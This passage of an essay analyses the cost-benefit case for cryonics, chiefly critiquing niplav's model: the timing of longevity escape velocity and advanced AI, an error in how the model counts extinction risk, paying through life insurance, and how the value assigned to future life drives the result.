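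If humanity survives, the early arrival of advanced AI improves the odds of revival for someone dying now. At a 1% annual risk of storage failure, they have a 90% chance of still being in storage in ten years and a 61% chance in 50. In the discussion in *Martin Randall's Shortform*, one participant objected that rapid AI progress would itself make society less stable, and suggested separating the risk that builds up with time from the risk that comes with the technology. Early arrival reduces only the first risk, but that still helps a person who would otherwise face the same dangerous transition later.

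For a healthy young person, the chance of ever needing preservation depends heavily on when escape velocity arrives. A mortality curve in *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2020), a post by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer niplav, gives a 30-year-old about a 0.5% chance of dying within ten years and a 43% chance within 50. If escape velocity is ten years away rather than 50, the chance that this person will ever need preservation is almost 90 times lower. The curve follows deaths from ageing, so it probably understates deaths from accidents, but the difference would remain very large. For a 70-year-old, the same curve gives a 31% chance of dying within ten years and 99% within 30, so someone of that age has much more reason to sign up.

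This changes which future a young person is insuring against. Suppose that the 30-year-old in the worked example expects any superintelligence to arrive in ten years. If it is aligned, they will almost certainly live to benefit from it without being preserved. If it does not come for a century, they will almost certainly die first. Keeping the other inputs fixed, their chance of being preserved and later revived is

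0.005 × 11.66% + 0.005 × 0.16% + 1 × 0.72% ≈ 0.8%

More than nine-tenths of this comes from the future without superintelligence, compared with only 6% for the person preserved today. For the 30-year-old, then, cryonics would mostly help if AI progress stalls. The calculation is rough because that person would probably be preserved decades from now, perhaps with better methods, and would have less of the century left to wait.

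An early end to ageing could also put people already in storage at risk. If it came well before revival technology, most living people would see no reason to join a cryonics organisation, which would have to maintain its tanks for years with few new members.

### niplav's cost-benefit model

niplav's model puts a dollar value on signing up at a given age. In outline:

value = P(still motivated) × P(alive at sign-up) × (benefit − cost)

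benefit = P(dying before escape velocity) × P(preserved) × P(revival) × quality × years gained × value of a year

| Input | niplav's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revival, once preserved | 5% | Published estimates averaging about 13%, taken as roughly 10% and halved for caution |
| Preservation, once signed up | 90% | A guess; Alcor did not answer a request for the real figure |
| Quality of preservation | About 65% | Guesses by cause of death, such as 85% for heart disease and 20% for Alzheimer's |
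| Years gained | 4,260 | Average of three estimates of lifespan without ageing |
| Value of a year | $50,000 | A common benchmark for judging medical treatments |
| Price of preservation | $90,000 | Alcor's charge for preserving the head only, with a surcharge for clients abroad |
| Staying motivated to sign up | 95% a year | A guess |

The 5% figure is weakly supported. The estimates it averages include Merkle's 85%, which assumes that civilisation survives, and Kaufman's much lower overall figure. niplav weighted the average by number of respondents, so most of it comes from about 1,100 answers to the 2012 LessWrong survey. As niplav acknowledges, the separate factor for quality probably counts some of the same damage twice. Multiplying the three probabilities for what happens after death gives an effective chance of revival of about 2.9%, less than a quarter of the figure in the worked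 example.

The original model set escape velocity at 2080. On that assumption signing up immediately was worth about $848,000 to a 20-year-old and about $3 million to a 40-year-old. In 2025 niplav reran it for Randall with earlier dates and a person aged 30:

- With escape velocity in 2030, signing up is never worthwhile. niplav found the same for people of any age.
- With escape velocity in 2040, it becomes worthwhile only between the ages of 41 and 45, and is worth less than $10,000.
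- With escape velocity in 2050, it is worthwhile immediately, but the value peaks at about $45,000 if the person waits 13 years.

niplav kept the revival chance at 5% throughout, though early and powerful AI might well raise it. That matters most for the middle date. Going by the inputs in the table, a person signing up at 30 would break even on the 2040 date with a revival chance of about 8%, but on the 2030 date they would need about 42%.

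The 2040 result also seems to depend on a mistake. A person who signs up in 2040 has no time to die before escape velocity arrives that year, so the benefit should be zero. It comes out positive because niplav's published code adds the accumulated risk of human extinction to the chance of dying before escape velocity, as if a provider could preserve people killed in an extinction. Without that addition, signing up would never be worthwhile at niplav's costs if escape velocity arrives in 2040. The same addition produces the advice to wait 13 years if it arrives in 2050, because the extinction risk builds up during the wait.

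### Cover can end when nobody needs it

niplav's cost side has a more important problem. The model includes the full $90,000 for preservation even when escape velocity arrives first and the person never needs it. LessWrong members had answered a similar argument years earlier by pointing out how people actually pay for cryonics. Most use life insurance, whose price depends on the risk of death, along with an annual membership fee. They can cancel both once medicine has made them unnecessary. Nobody refuses fire insurance this year because houses may be fireproof in 2075.

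In their example, a young person has a 10% chance of dying in the next 40 years, after which ageing is curable. This person is a tenth as likely to benefit from cryonics as someone certain to die, but also pays only about a tenth of the lifetime cost of cover, so the ratio of benefit to cost hardly changes.

Applying this to niplav's inputs makes a large difference. The table leaves out the mistaken extinction term and is for a person who signs up at age 30 in 2025.

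| Escape velocity | Chance of dying first | Expected benefit | Cost with $90,000 paid in every case | Cost with $90,000 paid only on death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.2% | $11,000 | $95,000 | $5,000 |
| 2040 | 1.0% | $64,000 | $100,000 | $11,000 |
| 2050 | 3.5% | $217,000 | $104,000 | $17,000 |

These benefits leave out the risk of extinction after revival. In niplav's model that risk would roughly halve them, partly because the code uses an annual risk after 2100 that is ten times the figure in the text. Even then, insurance is clearly worth buying for the 2040 and 2050 dates and about breaks even for 2030. Given niplav's valuation of future life, the insurance reply therefore overturns most of the rerun's pessimistic results.

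The reply has limits, partly because membership fees do not fall with a person's risk of death. In the table, these fees make up most of the remaining cost for a young member. Signing up also takes tens of hours, which nobody can recover by cancelling. Fixed-term insurance is cheap for the young but may expire before they die, while a policy for life costs much more in the early years. A real insurer also adds its expenses and profit to the price.

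A comparison that counts a young person's low premium must also count the low chance that this person will need preservation. Comparing a few hundred dollars a year with the full 12.5% chance of revival in the worked example would be wrong, because the 12.5% applies to a person already in storage.

The reply makes it less of a drawback to sign up early and reconsider later, but some calculators cannot show this. *Should You Sign Up for Cryonics?*, an interactive calculator, assumes that the user signs up now and does not compare this with waiting.

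### When future life has a very large value

All these results depend on how much a revived life is worth. In the online discussion *Probability of Cryonic Success?*, someone who had designed a calculator and tried it on people said this value was the hardest input to model and the one on which personal opinions made the most difference.

niplav's figures make a revived life worth 4,260 × $50,000, or $213 million. At a total cost of $100,000, signing up for a preservation that will certainly happen is then worthwhile at any revival chance above about 1 in 2,100. Kaufman's estimate of 1 in 567 passes easily. But Kaufman put a much lower value on revival in *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* and needed 1 in 33. He and niplav could agree on every probability and still make opposite decisions.

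Robin Hanson's 2009 valuation, which niplav quotes, lies in between. Hanson imagined someone who earns $50,000 a year and values a year of life at twice that. He discounted the years after revival at 2% annually, so even an endless life is worth only as much as 50 undiscounted years, or $5 million. He halved this because the person might only half identify with whoever wakes up. A 5% chance of revival is worth $125,000 on his assumptions. Without discounting or halving, the same 5% chance of niplav's 4,260 years is worth over $10 million.

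When the prize is large enough, its probability hardly matters as long as it is above zero. This also happens in Bostrom's simplest model, where a gain of many centuries justifies a very high risk of catastrophe. niplav left out lifespans of billions of years to limit this effect, but it returned in a second version of the model, which draws each input at random from a range. In that version, signing up at 20 was worth $18 million on average, but the median was about −$100,000. Most simulated cases lost money, usually because escape velocity came first, while a few very long and pleasant lives produced the high average. The best and worst outcomes also varied widely between runs, so the average is not very reliable.

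Some people respond by capping how much any prize can be worth. In *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager*, one participant considered a person who always turns down gambles with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning. Such a person treats no prize as worth more than 1,000 times the smallest loss they would bother to avoid. If that loss is $100, the cap is $100,000, and a 12.5% chance of revival is worth at most $12,500. Another participant replied that nobody should apply such a rule everywhere, since a $1 ticket with a one-in-10,000 chance of winning a million dollars is an excellent buy.

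A very large V also makes the decision depend only on whether P(good revival) is greater than k × P(bad revival), because C becomes too small to matter in the formula for net value. Supporters of cryonics mention this effect less often. Extinction risk then hardly affects the decision, since in the proportional case it lowers both probabilities by the same factor. A misaligned AI's willingness to revive people could decide the matter alone, even though it changed the total by only 1.5 points.

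Discounting would avoid this, but it has to apply to suffering as well. At Hanson's 2%, the 500,000 years in Story's virtual world would count as about 50 bad years, just as an endless good life would count as about 50 good ones. That would lower k from 117 to about 1 and make the original example strongly positive again. But few people would accept that nearly all of those 500,000 years of misery should count for nothing.
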